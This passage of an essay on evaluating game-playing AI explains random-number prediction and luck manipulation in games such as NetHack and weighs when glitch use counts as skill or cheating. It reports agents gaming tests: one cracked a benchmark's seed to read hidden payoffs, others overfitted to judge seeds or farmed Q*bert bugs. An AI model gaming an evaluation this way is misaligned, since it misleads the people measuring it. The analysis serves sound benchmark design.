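Random starting points are a weaker remedy. In a common version, the agent must do nothing for a random number of frames at the start. If that number lies between 0 and 30, the game has at most 31 different starts, and everything after the start is as fixed as before. A program can store a good list of actions for each start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well against random starts, and that in *Freeway* the idle frames have no effect.

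A neural network can also memorise a solution without storing it as a list of moves. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone compared two versions of a neural-network player on 61 Atari games. One version had trained on fixed games and the other on games with small random disturbances. The first scored higher when the games were fixed, but did much worse when they included mild disturbances. Its network had apparently come to depend on each game unfolding in exactly the same way.

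Sticky actions don't hide a PRNG, though, because an agent that can see which action took effect can still calculate the next random number.

### A coin with sixteen states

The small generator from the beginning is enough to show how prediction works. In symbols, its next state is X′ = (5X + 3) mod 16, where "mod 16" stands for the remainder after dividing by 16. Suppose a game uses it to flip a coin and announces heads if the new state is 8 or more, and tails otherwise. Starting from 7, the generator runs through these states:

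7 → 6 → 1 → 8 → 11 → 10 → 5 → 12 → 15 → 14 → 9 → 0 → 3 → 2 → 13 → 4 → 7

It visits all 16 states once and then starts again. The player never sees these numbers, only the flips:

T T H H H T H H H H T T T H T T

There are eight heads and eight tails in no obvious order, so the coin looks fair. But suppose a player knows the formula and sees the first flip land tails. Eight of the 16 states produce tails, so eight candidates remain. A second tails leaves five, because only five places in the cycle have two tails in a row. Heads on the third flip leaves two, and heads on the fourth leaves one. The generator must have gone through 6, 1, 8 and 11, so the next states are 10 and 5, which give heads and then tails.

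For half of the possible starting points, four flips leave two candidates. A fifth flip always identifies the right one, because no five-flip pattern occurs twice in the cycle.

An ordinary guesser expects to get 50 of 100 flips right. A predictor that guesses the first five at random and then calculates the other 95 expects to get 2.5 + 95 = 97.5 right, or up to 98.25 if it also uses what the early flips reveal. The predictor sees exactly what the ordinary guesser sees and reads no hidden memory.

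A player who can predict the coin flips and also influence when they happen can control the results. Suppose only heads wins, and some harmless move, such as walking into a wall, uses up one random number without a bet. The longest run of tails in the cycle is four, so a player who knows the state can win every bet by discarding at most four numbers before each one. A player who doesn't know the state gains nothing from discarding numbers, because heads is no more likely on the next flip than on the one they skipped.

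### What a real game demands

In the coin game, the player starts with most of the answer. In a real game, predicting and influencing random outcomes takes four separate steps, and a player can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The player first has to learn the formula. If the game's source code is public, the player can read it there. Otherwise someone has to disassemble the ROM or try the generators that programmers commonly use. Bischoff explains in *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere* that several older *Pokémon* games use a linear congruential generator, the same type as the coin's but with bigger numbers.

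The next step is to infer the generator's current state. This can be trivial. In *Pokémon Emerald* the seed is always zero, and in *Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum* the game computes it from the console's date and time and the delay before the player continues a saved game. If the seed could be anything, the player needs enough evidence to single it out. Telling apart the coin's 16 (2^4) states takes at least four flips. A 32-bit seed has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so identifying it takes at least 32 flips. The size of a gold pile that is equally likely to hold any number of pieces from 1 to 1,000 reveals about as much as ten flips.

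Then the player has to track every use of the generator. If the game draws a number to decide whether an unseen monster moves, the player has to count that draw too. In the coin game, a predictor that loses count by one gets only 10 of every 16 flips right, which is still more than half, so it might not notice the mistake at once.

Finally, the player times actions to get the wanted result, which is luck manipulation in the strict sense. *Emerald* changes its random number about 60 times a second, so the moment of a button press determines which number the game uses. Human players practise hitting the right sixtieth of a second, but a program that controls the emulator frame by frame doesn't need to.

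An agent that completes the first three steps can already predict the game, like the fourth agent in the falling-block example.

### How players took *NetHack* apart

The best-documented cases come from *NetHack*, a text-based dungeon game in which death is permanent and most players never win. To win, or *ascend*, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it out and offer it at the right altar. Random numbers decide almost everything in the game, and the source code is public, so anyone can read the formula that generates them. Many people play on public servers, where they can't alter the program, and a win there counts for more than one on a player's own computer.

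In 2009, NetHack's main weakness was its seed. Sartak explains in *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* that the game used the current time as the seed, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. Two people who started in the same second with the same character got the same dungeon. Sartak changed a copy of the game at home to accept any starting time, then generated thousands of first levels until one contained a wand of wishing, which grants the player nearly any item. Sartak then only had to start a game on the public server in the exact second that produced that level.

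This was difficult because the server's clock could be seconds or even minutes off and the server didn't display it. Sartak used the seed to measure the error, by starting a game on the server and generating games at home for the neighbouring seconds until one matched. The difference between the two times showed how far off the server's clock was. On one day, Sartak found a wand of wishing on the first level three times and, as a demonstration, died each time by kicking it. Sartak never used the method for a real win.

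Besides finding treasure, a player with a matching copy of the game at home can modify it to show the whole map, or try a dangerous move in it before making that move on the server. Sartak learned of the trick when another player, switch, correctly announced that a pile of gold across the room held 70 pieces. This form of prediction requires no arithmetic from the player, because the copy runs the formula itself. The player only has to give both games the same inputs.

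An administrator of the server responded by replacing the clock with an unpredictable seed, so players could no longer choose a good second. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, the game now reads this seed from the operating system. But a player called Adeon showed that the seed could still be inferred from the game itself. This is normally difficult because monsters move every turn and use up an unknown number of random numbers. Adeon relied on actions that have a visible random effect but take no game time, so monsters couldn't move between them and the count stayed exact. After enough observations, Adeon's program could identify the seed. Adeon then used the same actions to discard unwanted numbers until the next drink from a fountain was certain to grant a wish. In response, the administrator had the server reseed the generator during play.

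Players who build a tool-assisted run at home don't have to infer anything, since they set the computer's clock themselves. *Submission #5085* (dwangoAC, April 2016) presents a run that dwangoAC made with ais523 and ChrisS67, which wins in 2,071 turns. The three players set the clock to 00:13:02 on Friday 13 November 2015. The date makes the game harder, which they chose for show, and the seed gave them the shortest possible dungeon, 45 levels deep.

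During play, the team changed their luck by walking into walls. Each bump uses up a random number, normally with no other effect, and the run can do this up to 750 times a second. If an event has a 1% chance with each new number, getting it takes about a hundred bumps on average, or less than a seventh of a second at that speed. The team used this method to fill a shop with the magic rings they needed. They also used it to make a ring work immediately when it normally has a 1% chance of working each turn. To check results, they used saved states. For example, while trying to get a particular item onto a level, they would drink a potion that reveals objects, look for the item, and then load the state from before the drink.

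The best unassisted win at the time had taken 2,130 turns, only 59 more, so a low turn count alone is not a sign of luck manipulation. The difference in real time was much bigger. The fastest human wins took about an hour, while dwangoAC expected the run to take under ten minutes.

The most complete example is a bot called SWAGGINZZZ, which won NetHack on the public server in 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) dates the win to 2019. *SWAGGINZZZ*, by Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues, describes how the bot's makers managed each step even though they could not see the server's memory or choose its seed.

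They identified the seed from the character's belongings. A Tourist starts with random attributes, random amounts of gold, darts and camera charges, and several kinds of food, which together are enough to tell the possible games apart. Testing every seed after the game had started would have taken weeks, so they computed the starting belongings for all 4.3 billion seeds in advance and sorted the results into a database of about 100 gigabytes. Looking up a new game took at most 32 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining seeds.

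Keeping track of the generator caused the most trouble. The bot was a modified copy of *NetHack* that had to stay in the same state as the server, and drawing a single extra random number put the two out of sync. The team once called one of the game's own functions, apparently to find out which finger a ring should go on, and that function drew a random number. In one part of the dungeon, the game names corpses after former players, but the bot's copy had no records of any, so it drew one number fewer than the server. Ant nests depended on the game's start time instead of the generator, so a recording of a winning game that included one replayed correctly from only about one starting second in three. Whenever the two copies fell out of sync, the team saved the game, quit and started again under a new name.

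To get the random results it wanted, the bot stood at a fountain next to a wall. At each stage, the program made a copy of itself, which tried to complete a small task such as getting one wish. If the copy failed or died, the original bumped into the wall to use up one random number, then tried again with a new copy. When a copy succeeded, the original repeated the copy's inputs. This meant the bot could be very simple. Near the end of the dungeon, it made a fixed series of jumps without looking at anything, trying a huge number of times until the jumps worked. A human spent the first six of the seven minutes looking for a suitable fountain in an offline copy of the game, while the character on the server stood still.

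It is a little puzzling that this worked, since the server had started reseeding during play ten years earlier. The makers mention reseeding only when the server loads a saved game, so perhaps the newer version of *NetHack* on the server lacked the old patch. According to Ryan and colleagues, programmers soon removed the free actions the bot relied on.

### Getting lucky without a formula

SWAGGINZZZ needed to know the seed so that its copy of the game would match the server. Inside the copy, it tried repeatedly for a wish instead of calculating which random number would produce one. An agent that is allowed to retry the scored game itself doesn't need to know the seed either.

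In the offline setting of SpeedrunBench, an agent can break a game's randomness by editing a list of inputs between replays. In the set-up of Fujinuma and colleagues, the inputs fully determine a run, including the results of its random draws. Suppose a game draws a random number to decide whether a guard blocks a corridor, and in most runs he does. If the generator advances with every frame, waiting one frame before opening the door gives a different number. An agent that tries pauses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 frames and keeps the fastest run will end up with whichever pause kept the guard away. It may record that "waiting two frames helps" without finding out why.

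In the coin game, an agent submits a list of 100 guesses. The game always starts from the same state and reports only how many guesses were right. The agent first guesses heads every time. It then changes one guess at a time to tails, keeping each change only if the score goes up. After 101 plays, it has all 100 guesses right. It has beaten the predictor without knowing the formula, the state or even that the coin has a formula. The table shows the three players' expected scores, first with the same start and then with a starting state drawn at random.

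| Player | Same start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesser | 50 | 50 |
| List built by trial and error | 100 | 50 |
| Predictor | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The list contains information about random events that haven't happened yet, so it is not a non-anticipating policy. The agent got this information by keeping the guesses that had turned out right, without ever predicting anything.

Real games give less convenient feedback, but a search can still find many lucky outcomes. An event with a 1% chance will probably not happen in any one run, but over 200 replays with different timing, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If a run needs three such events, a single attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting all three. An agent that can see how far it got can find inputs that produce the first event, keep them, and vary only what comes later. That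 takes about a hundred tries for each event, or 300 in total. Saved states reduce the work further, because the agent doesn't have to replay the part it wants to keep.

Fujinuma and colleagues don't report that any of their agents manipulated luck, and there is no need to suppose it. Most of what an agent can improve in a slow run is ordinary waste, such as detours and avoidable deaths. But the frame count doesn't distinguish better planning from better luck. The supplied run for *Pokémon Blue*, for example, included a lost battle at the first gym, and Kimi K3 gained a lot of time by avoiding that loss. It could have done so with a better plan or with inputs that happened to produce better random numbers. More replays give an agent more chances to find both a better route and a luckier one.

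The search method of Bellemare and colleagues got its foresight in *Asterix* in a similar way. Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis have applied automated search to *NetHack* on a far larger scale. Their system runs the game deterministically and finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes for those seeds. This is an impressive result in a game that had resisted such systems for years. But each winning path is a list of inputs for one seed, and this kind of search can abandon any branch where the random rolls go badly. The 80% therefore can't be compared with the share of games that a player would win without retries.

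### Have AI agents predicted a game's random numbers?

No AI agent is known to have predicted a video game's PRNG unprompted. People designed the *NetHack* attacks, and SWAGGINZZZ was about 3,000 lines of hand-written rules.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case. The task was a *bandit problem*, in which the player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The test software generated its random numbers from a seed, which it passed along as a visible setting. One agent wrote 42 into its program as the seed. Another wrote a program that tried about 200,000 seeds until the data for the first round matched to within 10^−12, then reconstructed the hidden payoffs and picked the best option in every round. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared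 with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy.

That agent learned the formula, inferred the state and followed the generator from there, much as Sartak did when looking for a matching dungeon. Its job was easier because it only had to search a few hundred thousand seeds instead of 4.3 billion, and no wandering monsters used up random numbers in between. Shao and colleagues say they constructed the case to test whether their auditing method could recognise such tricks, so it shows that an agent can do this, but not how often agents would do it in an ordinary test. They also mention a report from the makers of EdgeBench, another benchmark, that agents had overfitted to seeds the judge used repeatedly. This is closer to replay than to prediction, because the agents benefited from meeting the same random cases again.

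A recent *NetHack* record came from exploiting the game's code, not from predicting its random numbers. In August 2026, *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (rez0, 2026) described using GPT-5.6 to reach first place on a public server's leaderboard for *NetHack* 5.0, with 29,926,212 points. rez0 had asked the model to look for bugs, and it found a memory bug that made it possible to duplicate valuable items.

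A month later, GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack* on another public server. Kenny believes this was the first win by an agent based on a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The game took 37,140 turns, about 18 times as many as SWAGGINZZZ needed. The agent could still have predicted an occasional result, but a player who could choose the outcome of every roll is unlikely to have needed so many turns.

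Agents may exploit a game's randomness more often than has been documented. Shao and colleagues found that shortcuts based on how a test generates its data are rarer than copied answers but harder to spot, since the submitted program can look like competent work. The bandit program opened no private file, and a reader who didn't know how the test generated its random numbers could have mistaken it for a very good strategy.

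## When is using a game's flaws a skill, and when is it cheating?

An evaluator who knows that an agent got its points by predicting the random numbers or triggering a bug still has to decide whether the score counts. Players, philosophers and AI researchers defend four main answers: anything the program permits is part of the game, only the intended skill counts, anything a human could do with the normal controls counts, or any method counts if the score is entered in a category that declares it.

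How surprising a solution looks is a poor guide to whether it is skill or cheating. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it played a type of move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now consider the move reasonable.

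The other result comes from *Q\*bert*, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained neural networks to play it using a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round they made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, let every copy play, and combined the best 50 into the next network. The networks saw only the screen and acted only through the joystick, but they found two bugs. In one, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and scores for the kill, but the game fails to deduct a life, so the agent can repeat this indefinitely. The other bug, which was previously unknown, occurs when the agent finishes the first level in a particular way. The game doesn't move on to the next level, and instead the platforms blink and the score rises rapidly.

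Three training runs with the same settings averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 games each. In the best run, the standard deviation was 433,050, far more than the average, so the agent can't have scored very high in every game. The figures would fit about eight games with nearly a million points each and 22 with very few.

Both systems were searching for more reward, and both surprised people who knew the games well. But the rules of Go exist in full outside any computer and allow a stone on the fifth line, and the match tested the ability to win under them. The only complete account of what earns points in *Q\*bert* is its program, which had a bug.

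### "If the program permits it, it is part of the game"

The best defence of this view comes from *speedrunning*, the hobby of finishing a game as fast as possible. Speedrunners make heavy use of *glitches*, flaws in a game's program that help the player. In *Code is Law*, Hemmingsen (2020) defends this practice by arguing that a game's code works like physics rather than a rule book, because nobody can make a program do something its code doesn't allow. If a character walks through a wall, then the wall was passable at that spot. Even if the designers wanted it to be solid, their wishes don't bind the player. A player who finds the gap has found a better technique under the same laws, as Dick Fosbury did when he started going over the high-jump bar backwards. Scully-Blaker makes a similar argument in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, saying that speedruns break the implicit rules that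 players assume but never the explicit rules, which are the code.

Dharna and colleagues explain that AI agents keep breaking researchers' tests because an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented", while a human player may respect a limit out of common sense. This is a good reason not to accuse the *Q\*bert* agent of dishonesty, but it doesn't make the agent's 263,242 points evidence of good play.

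Cheat codes are a serious problem for this view. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, an essay on speedrunning rules, Ricksand points out that programmers put these codes into the game themselves, so the code permits their use as much as it permits anything else. Speedrunners still ban them. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, players may not enter the secret phone number that restores their health, but in *Ocarina of Time*, a *Zelda* game, they may use a glitch that makes the hero practically invincible.

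Hemmingsen replies that speedrunning is about subverting the designers' plans, which a glitch does and a cheat code doesn't. This explains what speedrunners do, but it makes whether a method counts depend on the designers' intentions after all. His better reply is to restrict what the player may do, whatever the program allows. Just as golfers may not carry the ball to the hole, speedrunners may not alter the game's code to reach the ending and must use the controller. They may then use anything the program permits in response to agreed inputs. This is defensible, but people have to agree on the inputs, because the code doesn't specify which are allowed.

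In an AI test, it can also be unclear which program counts as the game. In *AI Finds A Way*, Jakob Foerster describes agents that earned more and more reward while learning to fight small battles in *StarCraft II*. They had learned to run their units out of the area where the research software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them. The software permitted this, but the rewards reflected the built-in player's skill.

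### "It counts only if it uses the intended skill"

CAISI's definition of cheating rests on the argument that points an agent earned without the intended skill are not evidence of that skill and shouldn't count, however clever the method. Ricksand discusses a similar position in the philosophy of sport called *interpretivism*, the view that a technique should be judged by the best account of the sport's purpose, including the skills it should test. Move 37 easily meets this standard, but exploiting the *Q\*bert* bugs doesn't if the intended skill is getting through the levels.

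Critics reply that designers' intentions are hard to determine, and that a strict reading of them would forbid too much. Speedrunners of *Ocarina of Time* make the hero walk backwards because he moves faster that way. They jump off ledges holding a bomb so the blast carries him further, and let him die when he will come back to life closer to the next goal. None of these tricks relies on a bug, but each uses a feature for a purpose the designers didn't have in mind.

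Ricksand suggests that a technique is acceptable if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Explosions push people in that world, so the bomb jump is acceptable, but walking through a solid wall is not. He concedes that this test doesn't help with abstract games, so it would be no use in the falling-block game.

An evaluator chooses the skill to be tested and announces it in advance, so they don't need to guess what the game's designer wanted. If the skill is finishing *Ocarina of Time* quickly with any feature that works as built, the bomb jump counts as skilled play.

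Stating the skill can also reveal that the score was a bad choice. In a 2021 *NetHack* competition for AI agents, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over, because the game gives points for that. Those agents found no bug, and fighting is a large part of *NetHack*. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards like this one from flawed environments, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. If the evaluator wanted to measure progress through the dungeon, they should change the score to measure it rather than disqualify these agents.

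### "It counts if a human could do it with the normal controls"

People design games for human hands and eyes, and many scores are meaningful because they can be compared with human records. That comparison seems fair only if a human could have used the same method. On this view, a solution that uses a glitch still counts as skill if a person could carry it out through the normal controls.

Speedrunners come close to this in practice. According to Hemmingsen, they are allowed to manipulate random results, but not with a program that displays the contents of RAM. They also can't use a controller that presses a button rapidly by itself or plays back a recorded sequence. In *Final Fantasy VII*, players avoid "random" battles by opening and closing the menu in certain places. This is allowed because it takes only knowledge and a controller.

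But what humans can do keeps changing. Some tricks require a button press within a single frame, which in many popular games lasts about a thirtieth of a second. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Super Mario Bros.* players considered many tricks possible only in tool-assisted runs. Humans later managed some of these by improving or finding another way to trigger them. The same AI run, using one of these tricks, would have been illegitimate one year and legitimate a few years later.

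A defender can replace "could a human do it?" with fixed limits on the buttons, the reaction time and the number of presses per second. Such limits are stable, and they are the right kind of rule for comparing how well agents and people carry out their moves. But they don't take into account where the moves came from. A person can memorise and perform a short list of inputs that a computer found in a million replays. The limits also allow the new *Q\*bert* bug, which works with an ordinary joystick and which someone has since reproduced on the original console.

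### "It counts in a category that declares it"

The last position is that no single standard applies to all play. People who hunt for glitches, plan routes or play live all show real abilities, and a contest is fair if everyone in it follows the same published rules. On this view, using a method is cheating only when someone passes it off as a different one. The *Cheating FAQ* from TASVideos, the main community for tool-assisted runs, says that a tool-assisted run is cheating only if someone presents it as unassisted, and that such runs should compete only with each other. Players who declare their tools can still cheat within the category, for instance by modifying the game.

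Speedrunners sort runs into categories with different rules. The basic category of most games is *any%*, in which the player may reach the end by any route, while *100%* usually requires collecting or completing nearly everything. *Glitchless* categories ban some or all glitches. In a *random-seed* category, each attempt takes place in a new world, while in a *set-seed* category the player knows the world in advance. The speedrunning rules for *Minecraft* have separate sections for random seed, set seed, glitchless and glitched runs, plus a shared section that applies to nearly all of them. The shared section bans altering the game's code for an advantage. It also bans reading most of the files that the game writes during a run, because they could reveal facts about the world.

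Players usually add a new category when a discovery upsets an old one. Hemmingsen gives the example of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, where players found a glitch that skips straight to the closing credits, and the any% record fell from around 53 minutes to 12. Players let the new records stand and added a category without the glitch, much as swimming kept a separate event for breaststroke after the front crawl proved faster.

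If a method is legitimate because a community says so, legitimacy is arbitrary and there is no ground for criticising the community's decisions. Ricksand notes that the same run could set a record or be invalid depending only on its date. *Ocarina of Time* players vote on what "glitchless" means, and the result is a long list of allowed and banned techniques. When Hemmingsen was writing, the "No Major Glitches" record for *Morrowind*, a huge role-playing game with over 400 quests, was 4 minutes and 56 seconds.

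Hobbyists can accept this, since a category only has to be enjoyable and fair to those who enter it. An evaluator must also publish, before anyone runs, a statement of what a score in each category is evidence of. This answers the objection, because the evaluator can then criticise a rule for letting in runs that don't provide that evidence. Declared categories therefore work best combined with the intended-skill position, which supplies the standard within each category. The other two positions can still serve as sets of rules, one for a category where any glitch is allowed and another for comparisons with human players.

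### What the speedrunners' categories leave open for AI

Speedrun categories are designed for human players, and some lose their meaning when an AI plays. The clearest example is the set-seed category, where a human knows the world in advance but still has to get every jump right, so execution matters more. A program can easily replay a perfect list of inputs, so in a deterministic game the category may test only whether the program has a good list.

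The distinction between live and tool-assisted play is also unclear, because a program that reacts live with superhuman timing doesn't fit in either category. In a 2009 competition, AI agents played *Super Mario* levels live, with no recorded inputs. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) still compares the event to a contest in making tool-assisted runs, because the agents often played extremely fast. Cook and colleagues also compare the winning program's risky moves and last-second saves to a tool-assisted run, but stress that people make real tool-assisted runs by hand.

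AI agents can also be at a disadvantage, because their "normal controls" are often more limited than a human's. In the Mario competition, each agent made a decision 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so an agent couldn't have performed a trick that depends on hitting one exact frame. In *Resident Evil 7*, speedrunners repeatedly change the frame rate in the settings menu, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing AI that has had access to a game's settings.

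Speedrunners also count only a player's best attempt. The *Super Mario Bros.* runner darbian estimates that he finished fewer than 2% of his 14,000 runs, but the unfinished ones don't count against his records. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent usually plays has to count its unfinished games too. Speedrunners don't mind who discovered a trick either, because they treat knowledge of a game as shared. In an AI test, it can matter a great deal whether the agent found a trick itself or read about it on a forum.

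### Five hard cases

The table shows how the four positions apply to five cases, assuming that the intended skill is playing well from the screen without knowing what comes next.

| Case | Does the program permit it? | Is it the intended skill? | Could a human do it? | Where it could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a button press to fix a random result | Yes | No | Yes | Luck manipulation allowed |
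| Playing a memorised level | Yes | Partly | Yes | Known level or set seed |
| Triggering a bug through ordinary play | Yes | No | Yes | Glitches allowed |
| Copying a piece sequence from a tool-assisted run | Yes | Only the execution | In principle | Known sequence |
| Duplicating items in *NetHack* with a bug found by an AI | Arguably | No | Yes, but not with game commands alone | Bug hunting |

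A human who presses a button on exactly the right frame to get a rare *Pokémon* needs very good timing and knowledge of how the random number generator works. Hemmingsen counts this kind of manipulation as knowledge of the game and not as skill, which seems to undervalue the timing a little. A program that controls the emulator can time the press easily, so an AI's press is evidence only that it knows how the generator works. The press doesn't show that either player can cope with bad luck.

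Memorising a route is a basic skill in speedrunning, so it would be odd to call it cheating when an AI does it. But a human who knows a level by heart still watches the screen and corrects small mistakes, which an agent replaying the stored route through *Montezuma's Revenge* could hardly do. If everyone may study a level in advance, a memorised route with live corrections is a legitimate solution, though it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new level.

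The *Q\*bert* agent had no concept of a bug and triggered this one through ordinary play, using only the joystick. Whether it deserves blame doesn't affect what its score shows. Luring the enemy off the edge takes some of the intended skill, since the agent has to be in the right place at the right moment. But because of the bug, the agent doesn't lose a life when it does this, so it can keep earning points that a correct program would have cut off after a few falls. An evaluator could list the result in a category that allows glitches and leave it out of the scores for normal play.

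*Someone Played a Perfect Game of Tetris* (Kottke, 2025) defines a perfect game as reaching the maximum score of 999,999 as fast as possible, starting at the highest speed and clearing four lines every time. According to MIT EECS's *A Tetris Space Race*, reaching the maximum with only four-line clears takes near-flawless luck as well as near-flawless play, because the right pieces have to come. The first player to do it used a tool to work out a sequence of moves and timings, which proved that a perfect game was possible but left open whether a human could play one in the normal way. Someone who copies such a sequence by hand, with the same pieces falling, shows impressive execution but not the ability to decide where to put an unexpected piece, and they have removed the luck that makes the feat so rare. Copying is honest in a category where the sequence is known, but it is fraud to present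 the result as an ordinary game.

The *NetHack* leaderboard case, from August 2026, is the hardest to classify as skill or cheating. rez0, a security researcher, had heard from a friend who showed off newly found bugs in an annual *NetHack* tournament, and wanted to do the same. Within a few hours, GPT-5.6 found a way to crash the game at any moment. After a well-timed crash, the game's recovery system restored an item in two places, so rez0 could copy the rarest objects in the game. Other players noticed the large number of wishes and alerted the server's developers, who fixed the bug before rez0 could use the easiest route to a huge score. rez0 still reached first place by using the wishes already obtained to prepare 603 magic scrolls, then summoning crowds of krakens and killing them for experience.

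Nothing in the program prevented this, but the crash came from how the game handled its text window, not from any move in the dungeon, so calling it part of *NetHack* is a big stretch. It wasn't deceptive, since rez0 published the method and the server knowingly lets such runs stay on the board. The problem is that the board lists scores from bug hunting alongside scores from playing, which will mislead anyone who sees only the number. The score is also the work of both GPT-5.6, which found the bug at rez0's request, and rez0, who decided what to do with it. The episode shows that the model can find a subtle flaw in a large program, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the model can survive in a dungeon.

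### Scoring reverse engineering on its own

Finding a flaw like that is difficult and useful, and an evaluation that only disqualifies it discards good evidence. The *NetHack* developers fixed the bug, then fixed a way around that fix, and credited rez0 on the server's main page. People learned something about the game from the new *Q\*bert* bug. Good finds can also take decades. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a *Super Mario Bros.* glitch that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game came out.

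*Tetris* provides the best example of a machine's discoveries helping human players. The AI program StackRabbit reached level 237 before the game crashed. It was playing a modified version, so its result isn't strictly comparable with human records, as Fortune (2024) points out. But its runs were very valuable as research because they helped players map where the game was likely to crash, which helped a human reach such a crash and "beat" *Tetris* for the first time.

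A separate score for reverse engineering could reward an agent for finding a flaw, showing that it works repeatedly, and explaining why it works. Using the flaw deserves separate credit because, as Cook and colleagues note, there is often a gap between finding a glitch and finding a purpose for it. Every agent should get the same materials, since finding a bug with the source code is a different task from finding it with only the game and a joystick.

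This score should not be combined with the one for live play into a single measure of how good an agent is at games, partly because a high score on one can hide a low score on the other. Suppose one agent gets 70 out of 100 for live play and 10 for reverse engineering, and another gets 10 and 70. A company that wants its software checked for flaws should choose the second agent, and a researcher studying quick reactions should choose the first, but neither could tell this from the averages, which are both 40.

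Averaging raw game points is even worse. A bug that an agent can repeat indefinitely earns as many points as the time limit allows, so the total depends largely on where the evaluator set the limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stopped each game after 25,000 steps, and a longer limit would have allowed more points with no more skill. Their three best-known *Q\*bert* results average about 95,000, which is not close to any of the three scores. It is nearly six times the second-best score and about a third of the best.

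Fujinuma and colleagues separate live play from the two settings in which agents edit a list of inputs. Models that can't process images can enter only those two settings. If an evaluator averaged each model's available results, one of these models might rank higher because it had skipped the hardest test.

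## What may the agent see, and how fast must it act?

In the two SpeedrunBench settings open to models without vision, no agent sees the game, so a high score there can't be evidence of visual skill. The skills a score measures also depend on other parts of the interface, such as how long the agent may think, how precisely it can press buttons, how often it may retry, and what help it brings with it. Two evaluators can therefore run the same model on the same game and test quite different skills.

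### Pixels, RAM or a description

The agent in the falling-block example read the game's RAM, so an evaluator could not claim that it could read the screen. If the RAM also held facts that no player could know, the evaluator could not claim that the agent played without foreknowledge. An evaluator who wants to make both claims has to keep the agent from reading RAM.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on popular games from the 1990s under strict rules. The model gets the raw picture and a short description of the goal and the controls. The rules ban both information taken from RAM and any *overlay*, such as markings drawn on the picture to show where the character can walk.

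Few Pokémon set-ups are this strict, even among those advertised as using vision. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze compared nine open-source harnesses that let language models play the games, and only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some that were advertised as letting the model "only see the screen, like a human" also gave it coordinates from RAM every turn, and in one the model never received the screenshot.

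Many evaluators want to test an agent's decisions without also testing how well it reads the screen, so they give it a description of what the screen shows. Keeping hidden facts out of that description is difficult. Game2Player, by Jiang and colleagues, allows programs only what a person could see or infer, and enforces this rule with two separate channels. One holds variables from the running game, and only the scoring code reads it. The other goes to the playing program and may include exact distances, speeds and cards the player has already seen, but not mines under unopened squares, the answer in a word game, future enemy arrivals or the next random number.

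If the screen shows a fact that a program lacks, the coding agent writing the program can ask for it, saying what the fact means and where it appears. In *Where the Water Flows*, the agent asked for the terrain and the movable objects. Its program solved no tasks without them and four with them, so a description that leaves out too much can make a capable agent look incapable.

The boundary holds only if the coding agent follows the rule, because the agent itself writes the code that extracts the visible facts. The rule also doesn't stop a program from calculating the next random number from results it has legitimately seen, as the fourth agent did in the falling-block game.

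### Live or paused

Zhang and colleagues first ran their games in real time, but the models took so long to choose an action that the situation they were reacting to had passed. So the researchers added VideoGameBench Lite, a version in which the emulator pauses until the model responds.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in May 2025, completed 0.48% of the live benchmark and 1.6% of the paused one. The two versions contain different games, so these scores don't show how much pausing helped. In the live version, Gemini reached the first checkpoint in only one game. If that checkpoint is 4.8% of the way through the game, reaching it would give an average of 0.48% over the ten live test games and 1.6% over the three paused ones.

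Models have improved greatly since then, but they are still slow. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol play web games from screenshots, it completed 354 steps per hour, or about one every ten seconds. A live game running at 60 frames a second would advance about 600 frames between decisions. Programs written by a coding agent, which play without calling a model, completed 7,775 steps per hour.

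Jiang and colleagues therefore pause the game for models that play from screenshots. With these pauses, GPT-6.1 Sol made 62.7% progress on their 50 test games, while human first-timers made 69.4% playing in real time. The result is decent evidence that the model chooses sensible actions, but it doesn't show whether the model could keep up with the game.

Even turn-based games can be too fast for language models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pokémon competition for AI agents, the usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for them, so the competition added a setting with almost unlimited time. In its other track, where agents race to the first gym, the ranking depends on whether speed is measured in time or in actions. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. A company that pays for waiting time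 would prefer Flash, while a researcher who wants few wasted moves would prefer Pro.

### When are human-like limits fair?

Ordinary programs have the opposite problem of acting too fast. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected on a screen, or about 15 frames at 60 frames a second, while a program can react on the next frame. A program can also press buttons faster than any person and hold one for exactly the right number of frames.

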